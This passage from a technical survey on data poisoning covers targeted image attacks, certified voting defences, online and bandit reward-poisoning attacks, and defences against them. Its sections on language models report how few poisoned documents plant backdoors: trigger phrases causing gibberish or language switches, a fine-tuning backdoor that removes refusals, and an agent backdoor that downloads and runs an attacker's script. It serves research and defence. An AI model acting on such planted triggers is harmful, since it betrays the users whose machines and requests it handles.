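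Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object to the use of average success rates. They used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 test images of planes misclassified as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack worked every time in 59% of the 900 cases and less than 40% of the time in 17% of them.

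To predict which images would be hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each image was classified correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against the plane images that the networks got right most consistently, and 94% of the time against those they got wrong most often. Some easy targets needed no attack, since a clean network already chose the attacker's intended class in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class across all ten classes. The prediction failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. In three of four tests there, the attack did worst on the images predicted to be easiest.

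An average success rate can overstate the danger from an attacker who needs to get one particular suitcase past a luggage scanner, because that suitcase may be hard to get misclassified. If any misclassified suitcase would do, the attacker can pick an easy one and will succeed more often than the average.

### A vote among models trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a certified defence that works whatever the poison looks like. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote on every new case. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part using only the record's content, which for images was the sum of the pixel values. An attacker who adds or deletes one record therefore changes only one part and can change at most one vote. The guarantee also requires that training on the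 same part always produces the same model, so Levine and Feizi fixed the order of the records and the random numbers used in training.

Suppose 60 of 100 models classify an image as a dog and 40 as a cat. With each change to the training set, an attacker can at best turn one "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which reduces the lead of 20 by two. After nine changes the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and after ten it is at worst 50 to 50. Levine and Feizi number the classes and settle a tie in favour of the lower number, so the guarantee covers ten insertions or deletions if "dog" has the lower number, but only nine if "cat" does. An altered record counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because its new content may put it in a different part. A certificate of ten therefore covers five altered records.

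In general, the certificate is half the winner's lead over the runner-up, rounded down, after subtracting one from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie. More parts allow larger certificates, but each model then has less data to learn from:

| Training set | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Insertions or deletions certified for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
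| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

The digits are easy to learn from a few dozen examples, so the defence loses little accuracy on them. On CIFAR-10 it loses a lot of accuracy and guarantees little. Its guarantee against nine changes covers only four altered images, while gradient matching at a 1% poisoning rate alters 500. The defence may still stop such attacks in practice, but the certificate doesn't prove that it will.

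The result is much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the images without using labels, and needs the labels in its own part of the training set only for the final step. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi kept 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

The same vote protects against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this requires a trigger that doesn't fool models trained on clean data. The models then vote on a stop sign with a sticker as they would on any other image, and the certificate for that image limits the additional effect of poisoning.

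Later work has improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* gets larger certificates by using each record in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that there may be little more to gain. It conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data into N/n parts already comes close to this limit, since each model gets just enough data to learn from. If the conjecture is true, the main way to tolerate more poison is to find learners that need less data.

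### Poisoning text from the web

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, much of which anyone can edit. Carlini and others argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Souly, Rando and colleagues wrote in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that this much text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical collection of training text.

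Researchers had usually measured the poison as a share of the training data, and a 2024 study by Zhang and others used 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker would then need 260 million poisoned tokens to reach 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, larger models are safer because they train on more data.

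Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

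Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared how unpredictable its output was.

The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and for every amount of clean data, but failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Carlini and others thought an attacker could poison a share about 1,700 times larger. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

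Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. The trigger's rarity probably matters too, as word rarity did in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. No amount of ordinary web text contains evidence about a made-up trigger phrase. The number of poisoned records is then a better measure of the attacker's effort than their share of the training data.

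### Order, density and later training

To run experiments with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned texts between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had seen.

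A model processes its training texts in batches and updates its parameters after each one. When the researchers packed many poisoned texts into the same batch, the attack needed more of them, possibly because the model has to make a certain number of updates in the attacker's direction. In one test with fully poisoned batches, the attack took about four batches of 1,024 texts, far more than 250 texts. This was true whether the poisoning started a quarter of the way through training, halfway or near the end, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen made little difference.

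Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and did not propose a general rule.

They found that success also depended on the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a model into an assistant. The language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In a similar experiment with Llama 3.1, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the order of the examples mattered more. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on enough clean ones afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. With the poisoned examples last, 100 were enough for the attack to work, but 20 were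 not.

These results don't show that 250 web pages can plant a lasting backdoor in a finished chatbot. The researchers chose gibberish and a change of language for the pretraining experiments because they could observe both in an unfinished model. They couldn't have observed a backdoor that switches off refusals, since a model without safety training doesn't refuse anyway. When they imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor was almost entirely removed.

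### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor could survive the later stages of training. They built agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The attacker wanted an agent to download and run a script from his server whenever a trigger appeared. He could rewrite the script at any time, so a single backdoor would let him do many things.

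Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. An attacker could also poison later stages of training, for example through the ratings people give a model's answers, but the attacker in this study altered only the web text.

The most effective poisoned documents simply stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a changelog or a manual. There were two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The table gives the share of prompts with the trigger on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts:

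| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts raises the rates, but an attacker whose trigger recurs often does get many attempts. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Poison that imitated conversations between a user and an agent was much less effective, reaching only 3.2% for the largest model with the file path. A filter that searches web text for such conversations would therefore miss the more effective attack.

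The backdoor survived the later training here, unlike the one in Pythia, but it took far more poison. At 0.1%, the training set contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced this to 2,500 for the largest model, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the full amount in the same series. The 1.4% is a rough figure, because it comes from a single run and a run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%. Even so, 2,500 documents hardly worked here, while a tenth as many reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour he wants and on the training that follows.

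Researchers don't yet know whether that number stays constant for much larger models. Hu and colleagues' three models were all trained on the same amount of text, so their results suggest that larger models are easier to attack but can't show what happens as the training set grows. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of text, but their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. If the number does stay constant, a larger training set helps the attacker, who has more places to plant documents but doesn't need to plant more of them.

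## Poisoning learners that update as data arrive, from 2018

In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, poisoned examples did more harm at the end of training than at the start. Order matters even more for a learner that updates after each item and never returns to old data. An attacker can choose when to act, and can watch the model and respond. From 2018, researchers worked out how much this helps the attacker, starting with learners that get full feedback.

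### What becomes of one false item

Suppose a site estimates how many minutes visitors spend on an article and updates the estimate after every visit. One simple rule uses a constant step of 0.1:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (observation − old estimate).

If an attacker adds 10 minutes to one observation, the estimate rises by 1 minute. Each later visit reduces the error to nine tenths of its previous size, so about 12% (0.9²⁰) remains after 20 more visits and less than 1% after 44.

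A running average follows the same rule with a step of 1/t at visit t. The same false 10 minutes at visit 5 raises the estimate by 2 minutes, and each later visit t leaves (t − 1)/t of the error. Between visits 6 and 100 these fractions multiply to

5/6 × 6/7 × … × 99/100 = 5/100,

which reduces the 2 minutes to 0.1. At visit 95 the false item adds only 0.105 minutes, and the last five visits reduce that to 0.1 as well. The position of the item makes no difference to the final average.

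It does make a difference if the site uses the estimate all along. The table gives the error in minutes after 100 visits, and the sum of the errors in all 100 estimates:

| Position of the false item | Constant step: final error | Constant step: sum | Running average: final error | Running average: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 31.0 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 7.1 |
| 95 | 0.59 | 4.7 | 0.10 | 0.6 |

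With a constant step, an attacker who cares only about the final estimate should wait, but one who wants the estimate to be wrong throughout should start early under either rule. If the step shrinks faster, early items have the most effect even on the final estimate. With a step of 1/(2t), the false item at visit 5 leaves a final error of 0.23 minutes, compared with 0.05 minutes for the one at visit 95.

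### Attacking the final model or every model

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two settings by the attacker's goal. In the semi-online setting, the attacker targets only the final model, as when a company trains on a stream of data and then deploys the result. In the fully online setting, the attacker targets every intermediate model as well, as with a tool that predicts share prices while it learns. If f(w) measures how badly a model w performs, the semi-online attacker maximises f(w_T) for the final model, and the fully online attacker maximises the sum of f(w_t) over all T models.

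The learner is a linear classifier that takes one gradient step per item. The attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and may alter up to K items. The learner clips every feature to the range −1 to 1, which rules out a single enormous outlier.

The gradient method for batch learners doesn't work here, because it relies on the trained model minimising a training loss, and a model that has taken one step per item generally doesn't. Wang and Chaudhuri instead followed the effect of an item through every later update and multiplied the effects together, as with 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × … in the example above. The attacker also has to decide which items to alter. With 400 items and 40 changes there are more than 10⁵⁵ possibilities, so they tried three shortcuts:

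- The incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever item currently has the largest effect.
- The interval attack alters K items in a row and searches for the best place to start.
- The teach-and-reinforce attack alters some items at the beginning and then evenly spaced ones in the rest of the stream.

They tested these on artificial data, handwritten digits, pictures of footwear and spam. The incremental and interval attacks did best when only the final model mattered, and teach-and-reinforce did best when every model mattered. Except on the artificial data, the online attacks did more damage than simple label flips or a batch attack that ignored the order of the stream. The incremental and interval attacks chose these positions:

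| Learner's step size | Only the final model matters | Every model matters |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Mostly the start |
| Shrinks like 1/√t | End | Mostly the start |
| Shrinks like 1/t | Start | Start |

This agrees with the arithmetic for a single false item. The fastest-shrinking steps were a quarter or a half of 1/t, so early items counted most even for the final model. The learners that used these steps were also the most vulnerable, and Wang and Chaudhuri suspected that this was because they depended heavily on a few items. They recommended averaging the models from the second half of the stream, but left open the question of how vulnerable such averages are. For the constant-step estimate, averaging the last 50 of 100 values means that one false item can add at most 0.2 minutes, rather than 1.

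Timing can also hide an attack. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) prepared an image classifier over 1,000 updates while keeping its accuracy almost steady. One more update then cut accuracy from 82% to 28%. An attacker may not even need to alter the training data, and *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) examines attacks that change its order instead.

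### Planning without seeing the future

Few real attackers could read a whole data stream in advance. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) studied an attacker who sees the current model and each new item as it arrives, and can alter that item before the learner receives it. The attacker knows the learner's update rule but not the future items or the distribution they come from.

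They treated the attack as a control problem, like steering a boat in gusty wind. The state is the current model together with the incoming item, and the control is the altered item that the attacker passes on. The learner's update rule then produces the next model, and chance supplies the next item. In every round the attacker pays

λ × (distance of the model from his target) + (size of his change to the item),

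where λ sets how much he cares about the target. He wants the lowest total, with each round counting 1% less than the one before.

To plan ahead, the attacker assumes that the future will resemble the past. He simulates future items by sampling from those he has seen, and computes the best changes to, say, the next 100. He makes only the first change, then plans again when the next item arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which, before the attack starts, a program learns by trial and error how to alter an item in any state.

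In one test, the learner had to find the centres of two clusters of points, at −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2 and would normally have moved inwards, but the attacker wanted them to move out to −3 and +3. Over 500 items, the total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 1,256 with an attacker who knew the whole stream. It was 1,265 with the replanning attacker and 1,267 with the one trained by reinforcement learning, so not knowing the future items raised the total by less than 1%.

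An attacker who minimised only the current round's cost did badly, at 3,372. The learner's step was 0.01, so even a large change to an item moved the estimates very little at first, and this attacker judged such changes not worthwhile. But each shift lasts for many rounds, so the planners made large changes early and small ones later to hold the estimates in place.

On ten real datasets, the replanning attacker matched the one who knew the future in all seven cases where he could plan 80 items ahead. He did worse in the other three, where limited computing time restricted him to 20 items. He had also seen 1,000 earlier items from a source that never changed. Earlier items would predict later ones less well on a news site, where readers' interests shift from day to day. But for a stable source, assuming the attacker knows the whole stream doesn't exaggerate the danger much.

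### Filtering a stream

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, examined which filters could stop an attacker from steering a learner to a particular model by adding items to its data stream. The learner was a logistic regression classifier. An item with features x and label y (+1 or −1) moves the classifier's weights in the direction y·x, so the attacker can add items for which y·x points from the current weights towards the target weights.

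A filter that only limits the size of each item never stops this attack. The number of items the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision they want, so getting within 1% of the target takes about twice as many items as getting within 10%. A tighter limit slows the attacker down but also rejects clean data.

Filters based on class centres can do much better. Consider a case with one feature, where the positive examples centre on +1 and the negative ones on −1. If the filter accepts items within 0.8 of their class centre, positive items must lie between 0.2 and 1.8, and negative ones between −1.8 and −0.2. Then y·x is always positive, so every accepted item raises the weight and the attacker cannot make it negative, however many items are added. If the filter accepts items within 1.2, it lets through an item at −0.2 with a positive label, which lowers the weight, and enough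 such items will reverse the classifier.

In some cases, removing the attacker's control over labels has a similar all-or-nothing effect. He can reach his target quickly if there are small, correctly labelled items that point towards it, but if no correctly labelled item does, he may be unable to reach it however many items he uses.

The slab filter of Steinhardt and colleagues looks only along the line between the class centres. In experiments on four datasets, it was the most effective of the three filters, and it could accept 70% to 80% of clean examples while, according to the theory, still making the reversed model unreachable. But the learner calculated the class centres from clean data that the attacker couldn't alter, and the filter is much weaker without such data.

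Wang and colleagues also considered a weaker attacker, who sees only past data and can add items only at positions fixed in advance. They call this setting "fully online" too, because the attacker wants high losses throughout the stream. The damage the attacker can do depends on how hard the task is. In one theoretical example, each clean item contains everything the learner needs to know, and an attacker who adds one item for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean items.

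In another, there are 10,000 features and each clean item carries information about only one of them. About 1,000 poisoned items arrive between two clean items that concern the same feature, and each poisoned item can affect all the features at once. With the same share of poison, the attacker almost certainly causes errors on at least half of the first million clean items. The experiments showed the same pattern. Poisoning did the least damage on a simple medical dataset with nine features, while a film review classifier with a weak filter made more errors than there were poisoned items.

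### Guarantees against attacks on a stream

Another defence relies on the dates of the training data, because an attacker who can post thousands of fake pages in a day can't easily make them look a year old. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore measures an attack by how early it starts and how long it lasts, with no limit on the number of poisoned items. Its learner trains a new model in each period on recent data only, and the latest models vote on each prediction.

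If the learner trains a model every month on the previous two months of data, an attack that lasts one month can affect at most two models. If 12 models vote 9 to 3, the attacker can only reduce the lead to 7 to 5. The proof resembles Levine and Feizi's, with periods of time in place of separate parts of a dataset. It doesn't cover an attack that lasts many months. Because older models also vote, the learner responds more slowly to real changes.

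Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, instead limited the long-run damage from an attacker who watches the model and responds to it. Each item comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε. When the learner estimates an average with a constant step, the attacker can place his items up to a distance r from the true average. Over time the estimate follows the average of the incoming data, so he can shift it by at most ε·r on average. If 5% of visits are false by up to 10 minutes, that is half a minute. (Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector allowed a larger shift because its region of accepted points moved along with the estimate.)

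The certificate of Bose and colleagues also accounts for random fluctuations around this shift, and they derived a similar one for linear classifiers. In their tests on image classifiers with 1% to 5% poisoned data, none of their attacks raised the loss above the certified limit. The certificate doesn't yet cover deep networks, but an operator can use it to choose a step size that balances accuracy against robustness.

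### When a false change looks like a real one

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked which limits on the attacker make a guarantee possible at all. In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, and can't go back to earlier ones. Hu and Duan studied learners that fit each new task but pay a penalty for moving away from the previous model. In the simplest case the model is a single number:

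new estimate = c × (old estimate) + (1 − c) × (new observation).

The learner can use a different c for each task. A constant step of 0.1 gives c = 0.9, and a running average gives c = 1 − 1/t.

Hu and Duan assumed that all tasks share the same true model, and asked whether the learner's error shrinks to zero as the number of tasks T grows. The answer depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large his changes are, and whether they shift the data in one direction on average:

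| Poisoned tasks | Size of changes | Average shift | Convergence guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Yes | None |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Yes or no | None |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes |
| A constant share | Limited | No | Yes |

"Unlimited" here means that the average squared size of a change grows at least in proportion to T.

To see why the first row holds, suppose the true value is 5 and the attacker adds 2 to every observation. If the learner always keeps some weight on its starting estimate, a bad start never wears off, even without an attack. If that weight shrinks to zero, the estimate ends at 7. No choice of c avoids this, because the learner receives the same observations as it would if the true value were 7, in which case 7 would be correct. Kearns and Li's limit on malicious examples rests on the same kind of ambiguity.

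In the proof, the attacker poisons every task. If he shifted only one task in ten by 2, a running average would end at 5.2. A learner without a guarantee may therefore end up with a small lasting error or a ruined model.

An attacker can also prevent convergence with changes that average to zero, if they are large enough. Averaging T observations divides the noise variance by T, but if the attacker raises that variance in proportion to T, the error stays the same however long the learner continues.

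Hu and Duan designed a defence against attacks on a fixed number of tasks. It looks for sudden jumps in the model, which could come from a poisoned task or from a clean task correcting earlier poison. The method compares the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the result is far above its recent average, the learner discards both updates. In a linear model where the attacker alters only labels, the error then falls at least as fast as K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks may require four times as many tasks in total to keep the error equally low.

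They tested this detection method on two image classifiers, each with 100 tasks, 10 of which they chose at random and poisoned. The method detected every attack, including those on the CIFAR-100 images, where accuracy had given no clear sign of the poisoning.

Discarding updates is useless when nearly every task contains poison. When the attacker's changes are limited and have no average shift, Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty so that the model moves less in the directions where noise would do the most harm. In their tests, the model learned faster this way than with a standard penalty. But the attacker decides whether his changes have an average shift, and if he poisons a constant share of tasks, adding a shift moves his attack from the last row of the table to the first.

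### The campaigns against Gmail's spam filter

Mason had seen no sign in 2008 that spammers were poisoning filters, but ten years later they were trying it on a large scale. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that his anti-abuse team at Google was seeing some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that Gmail's filter would learn to accept them. There were at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them succeeded.

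False reports of this kind can look like a real change in users' tastes. Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, and comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic before deploying it. Limits on each user are less effective if attackers can buy more accounts, and he describes an active black market for accounts.

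He also recommends keeping a fixed set of carefully chosen messages that every new classifier must classify correctly before it is deployed. False reports can't change this set, and it gives the operator evidence from outside the stream, which the learners in Hu and Duan's proof lack. The set can still miss an attack on messages unlike any it contains, such as the focused attack on SpamBayes.

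## Steering a bandit learner by changing its rewards, 2018

A bandit learner rarely pulls an arm that looks bad, so unlike the online learners above, it gets little uncorrupted data to correct an estimate that is wrongly low. In October 2018, Jun and colleagues published attacks that exploit this against two standard learners, epsilon-greedy and UCB.

### What the attacker does in each round

In each round, the attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and the genuine reward. He subtracts an amount of his choice, which may be zero, before the reward reaches the learner.

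The attacker wants the learner to pull the target arm in T − o(T) of the T rounds, so the share of rounds spent on other arms shrinks to zero as T grows. He also wants the sum of the sizes of his changes to rewards to grow far more slowly than T. Neither the attacker nor the learner knows the arms' mean rewards, but both know the noise level σ.

In the earlier news site example, article A has a mean reward of 0.6, article B has 0.4, and σ = 0.1. The attacker's target is B.

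### If the attacker knew the means

The attack is easy if the attacker knows that A is better by exactly 0.2. Whenever the learner shows A, the attacker subtracts 0.2 plus a small margin from the reward, and he leaves B's rewards unchanged. With a margin of 0.05, A's recorded mean is 0.35. This is now an ordinary bandit problem with B as the best arm, so the learner's guarantee implies that it shows A only about log T times. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack. With more arms, the attacker lowers each arm's rewards by its gap to the target plus the margin, and ignores arms that are already worse than the target by more than the margin.

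A small margin between the articles' recorded rewards reduces how much the attacker must change each reward, but it can increase the total change. UCB keeps returning to A until A's bonus, 3σ√(log T / N), falls below the margin. With a margin of 0.05, that takes about 497 pulls of A in a million rounds, and the attacker changes the reward by 0.25 each time, or 124 in total. With a margin of 0.2, he changes it by 0.4 each time but for only about 31 pulls, or 12 in total. If he knows T in advance, the margin that minimizes the total change grows like √log T.

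The constant attack requires less knowledge. The attacker subtracts the same amount from the reward of every arm except the target, and he succeeds only if this amount exceeds the largest gap. If there is a third article with a mean of 0.5, subtracting 0.15 from both rivals leaves A at 0.45, still ahead of B, so the learner settles on A and the attacker keeps changing rewards without achieving his goal. Subtracting 0.25 works, but it is more than he needs for the third article. In a simulation with a gap of 1, subtracting 1.2 succeeded but 0.8 was too little. An attacker who doesn't know the gaps can only guess a large amount and change the rewards more than necessary.

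### Why praising the target is expensive

The attacker could also make the learner prefer B by leaving A's rewards alone and adding 0.25 to every reward for B. But a successful attack makes the learner pull B in nearly every round, so the attacker would have to alter nearly every reward, adding a total of about 250,000 over a million rounds, compared with a total change of 124 when lowering A's rewards. The attacker couldn't stop after a while either, because unaltered rewards would gradually bring B's average back towards 0.4. Lowering A's rewards avoids this problem because each reduction also makes the learner less likely to pull A, the only arm whose rewards the attacker has to alter.

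This comparison applies to rewards altered while the learner is running. An attacker can instead add fake records to a stored log before launch. For that setting, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reward Suppression* that when every record must stay within the permitted range, the most efficient attack may have to include direct promotion.

### Epsilon-greedy and the confidence bound

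The main contribution of Jun and colleagues is an attack that works without knowing the means. The attacker sees every genuine reward, so he can estimate the means himself and allow for the error in his estimates. After N pulls of an arm, he assumes that its genuine average is within

β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · log(π²KN² / 3δ) )

of its true mean. K is the number of arms, and δ is the risk he accepts of being wrong. The formula spreads this risk over every arm and every possible N, so that with probability at least 1 − δ the assumption holds for all arms throughout the run. For two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.31 after one pull, 0.05 after 100 and 0.007 after 10,000.

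Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker acts only when the learner pulls an arm other than the target. He then subtracts just enough to bring that arm's recorded average down to a ceiling:

ceiling = (target's average) − 2β(number of target pulls).

If the recorded average is already below the ceiling, he does nothing. The table follows the first four showings of article A, with invented rewards:

| Earlier showings of B | B's average | Ceiling for A's average | A's genuine reward | Subtracted | A's recorded average |
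|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.205 | 0.62 | 0.825 | −0.205 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.304 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.198 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.361 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.335 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.381 | 0.59 | 0.070 | 0.381 |

The first change is large because the attacker knows very little about B after one showing. The low first record still helps the attacker by keeping A's average under the ceiling for the next two showings.

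The attack works if B's average is above A's whenever the learner exploits. The proof needs only the confidence bound:

1. When the attacker enforces the ceiling, B's average is at most its true mean plus β. The ceiling is 2β below that average, so it is at most B's true mean minus β.
2. The attacker never alters B's rewards. B's average therefore stays genuine, and later on it is still above its true mean minus β, because β only shrinks as B collects more pulls.
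3. A's recorded average can't change until the learner pulls A again. Until then, B's average is higher.
4. The learner can pull A again only through random exploration. The attacker then enforces a new ceiling, and the argument starts over.

The factor of 2 in the ceiling covers the worst case, in which B's average starts β too high and later falls to β too low.

The total subtracted from A is the number of pulls times the difference between A's genuine average and the latest enforced ceiling. In the table, that is 4 × (0.605 − 0.381), or about 0.9. As the estimates improve, the cost per pull approaches the true gap of 0.2. If the exploration probability falls like 1/t, the learner pulls A about log T times, and the total cost is at most of the order of

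(sum of the gaps) · log T + σK√log T,

ignoring factors of log log T. The attacker doesn't need to know how fast exploration falls, but his cost depends on it. Against a learner that explores 10% of the time forever, he would pay about 10,000 over a million rounds, but that learner would lose about as much without any attack by showing B at random.

### UCB and its growing bonus

The same ceiling isn't enough against UCB, which also pulls an arm with a lower average if its bonus is large enough. Jun and colleagues therefore push the rival arm further down:

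ceiling = (target's average) − 2β(number of target pulls) − Δ₀,

where Δ₀ is a margin that the attacker chooses. He leaves the first reward of each arm alone.

By the argument above, B's average stays at least Δ₀ above A's until the next pull of A. The learner can then return to A only if A's bonus makes up the difference, so 3σ√(log t / N) must be greater than Δ₀. This means that N, the number of times the learner has pulled A, is less than 9σ² log t / Δ₀². Allowing for the first pulls, the learner pulls A at most

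2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) · log T

times. If Δ₀ equals the noise level of 0.1, that is about 126 pulls in a million rounds. Each costs the attacker about 0.3, the gap plus the margin, or 38 in total, and the bound allows up to 24 more for errors in his estimates.

A larger margin reduces the number of pulls, much as in the oracle attack. An attacker who knows T can choose a margin of the order of σ√log T, which limits the learner to a fixed number of pulls of A. His total change to the rewards then grows only like Kσ√log T, and the part that depends on the gaps doesn't grow with T. The total grows more slowly than in the oracle attack with a fixed margin, even though the attacker knows less about the arms, because knowing how the learner calculates its bonus helps him more than knowing how good the arms are.

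### The simulations

Jun and colleagues tested both attacks with two arms and normally distributed rewards. For epsilon-greedy, the better arm had a mean of 0.1 and the target a mean of 0, both with a noise level of 0.1, and the learner explored with probability 1/t in round t. In the first 10,000 rounds, it pulled the target 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without. Exploration alone gives each arm about five random pulls, so the attack swapped the roles of the two arms. The attack had to change the rewards by a larger total amount when the gap between the arms' means was larger, and this total grew in proportion to log t, as the theory predicts.

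Against UCB, the attack made the learner pull the target arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 pulls of the target without an attack. The paper describes the reward distributions only as the same as those used for epsilon-greedy. A gap of 0.1 between the arms' mean rewards and a noise level of 0.1 would be consistent with the 156 pulls, since UCB would then pull the inferior arm roughly 145 times without an attack.

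One of the two remaining pulls was the better arm's first, and the attacker does not alter the reward from that pull, so he altered at most one reward in 10 million rounds. An arm pulled twice in 10 million rounds has a bonus of 0.3 × √(16.1/2), or 0.85. If its recorded average is more than 0.85 below the target arm's, the learner does not pull it again. To lower the average of two rewards that far, the attacker has to subtract about 1.9 from one of them, 19 times the gap between the arms.

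### An attack on any learner

Both attacks are built for a particular algorithm. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed one for an attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses. Whenever the learner pulls a rival arm, the attacker subtracts

(rival's genuine average) − (target's genuine average) + β(rival's pulls) + β(target's pulls),

or nothing if this is negative. The amount is almost certainly at least the true gap, so the attack resembles the oracle attack with estimates in place of the means. If the learner's regret is of the order of log T, the learner pulls the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the cost is also of the order of log T.

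In simulations with two arms and a noise level of 0.1, this attack had to change the rewards by slightly more in total than the specialised attack did against epsilon-greedy, and by much more against UCB. This is probably because the attack makes the rival arm look only slightly worse than the target once the estimates are good. UCB often returns to an arm that looks only slightly worse, and the attacker has to change the reward each time, whereas epsilon-greedy returns at the same rate however bad the arm looks.

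Liu and Shroff described their result as the first to show that no good bandit algorithm is immune to such an attacker. Good algorithms have low regret, so they soon stop testing arms that look inferior, and an attacker can steer them with a small total change to the rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves a related limit for learners like Exp3, whose regret may grow like a power of T. An attack that works on every learner with regret of order T^α must change the rewards by a total of at least order T^α. For regret of order √T, which is Exp3's guarantee apart from a logarithmic factor, the total change must grow at least like √T, much faster than log T.

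### The cheapest attack on UCB

Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T could also get the cost down to √log T. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, showed that he can, apart from factors of log log T. Instead of a fixed margin Δ₀, the attacker uses one that grows with the number n of times the learner has pulled the rival:

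margin = 3σ · eⁿ.

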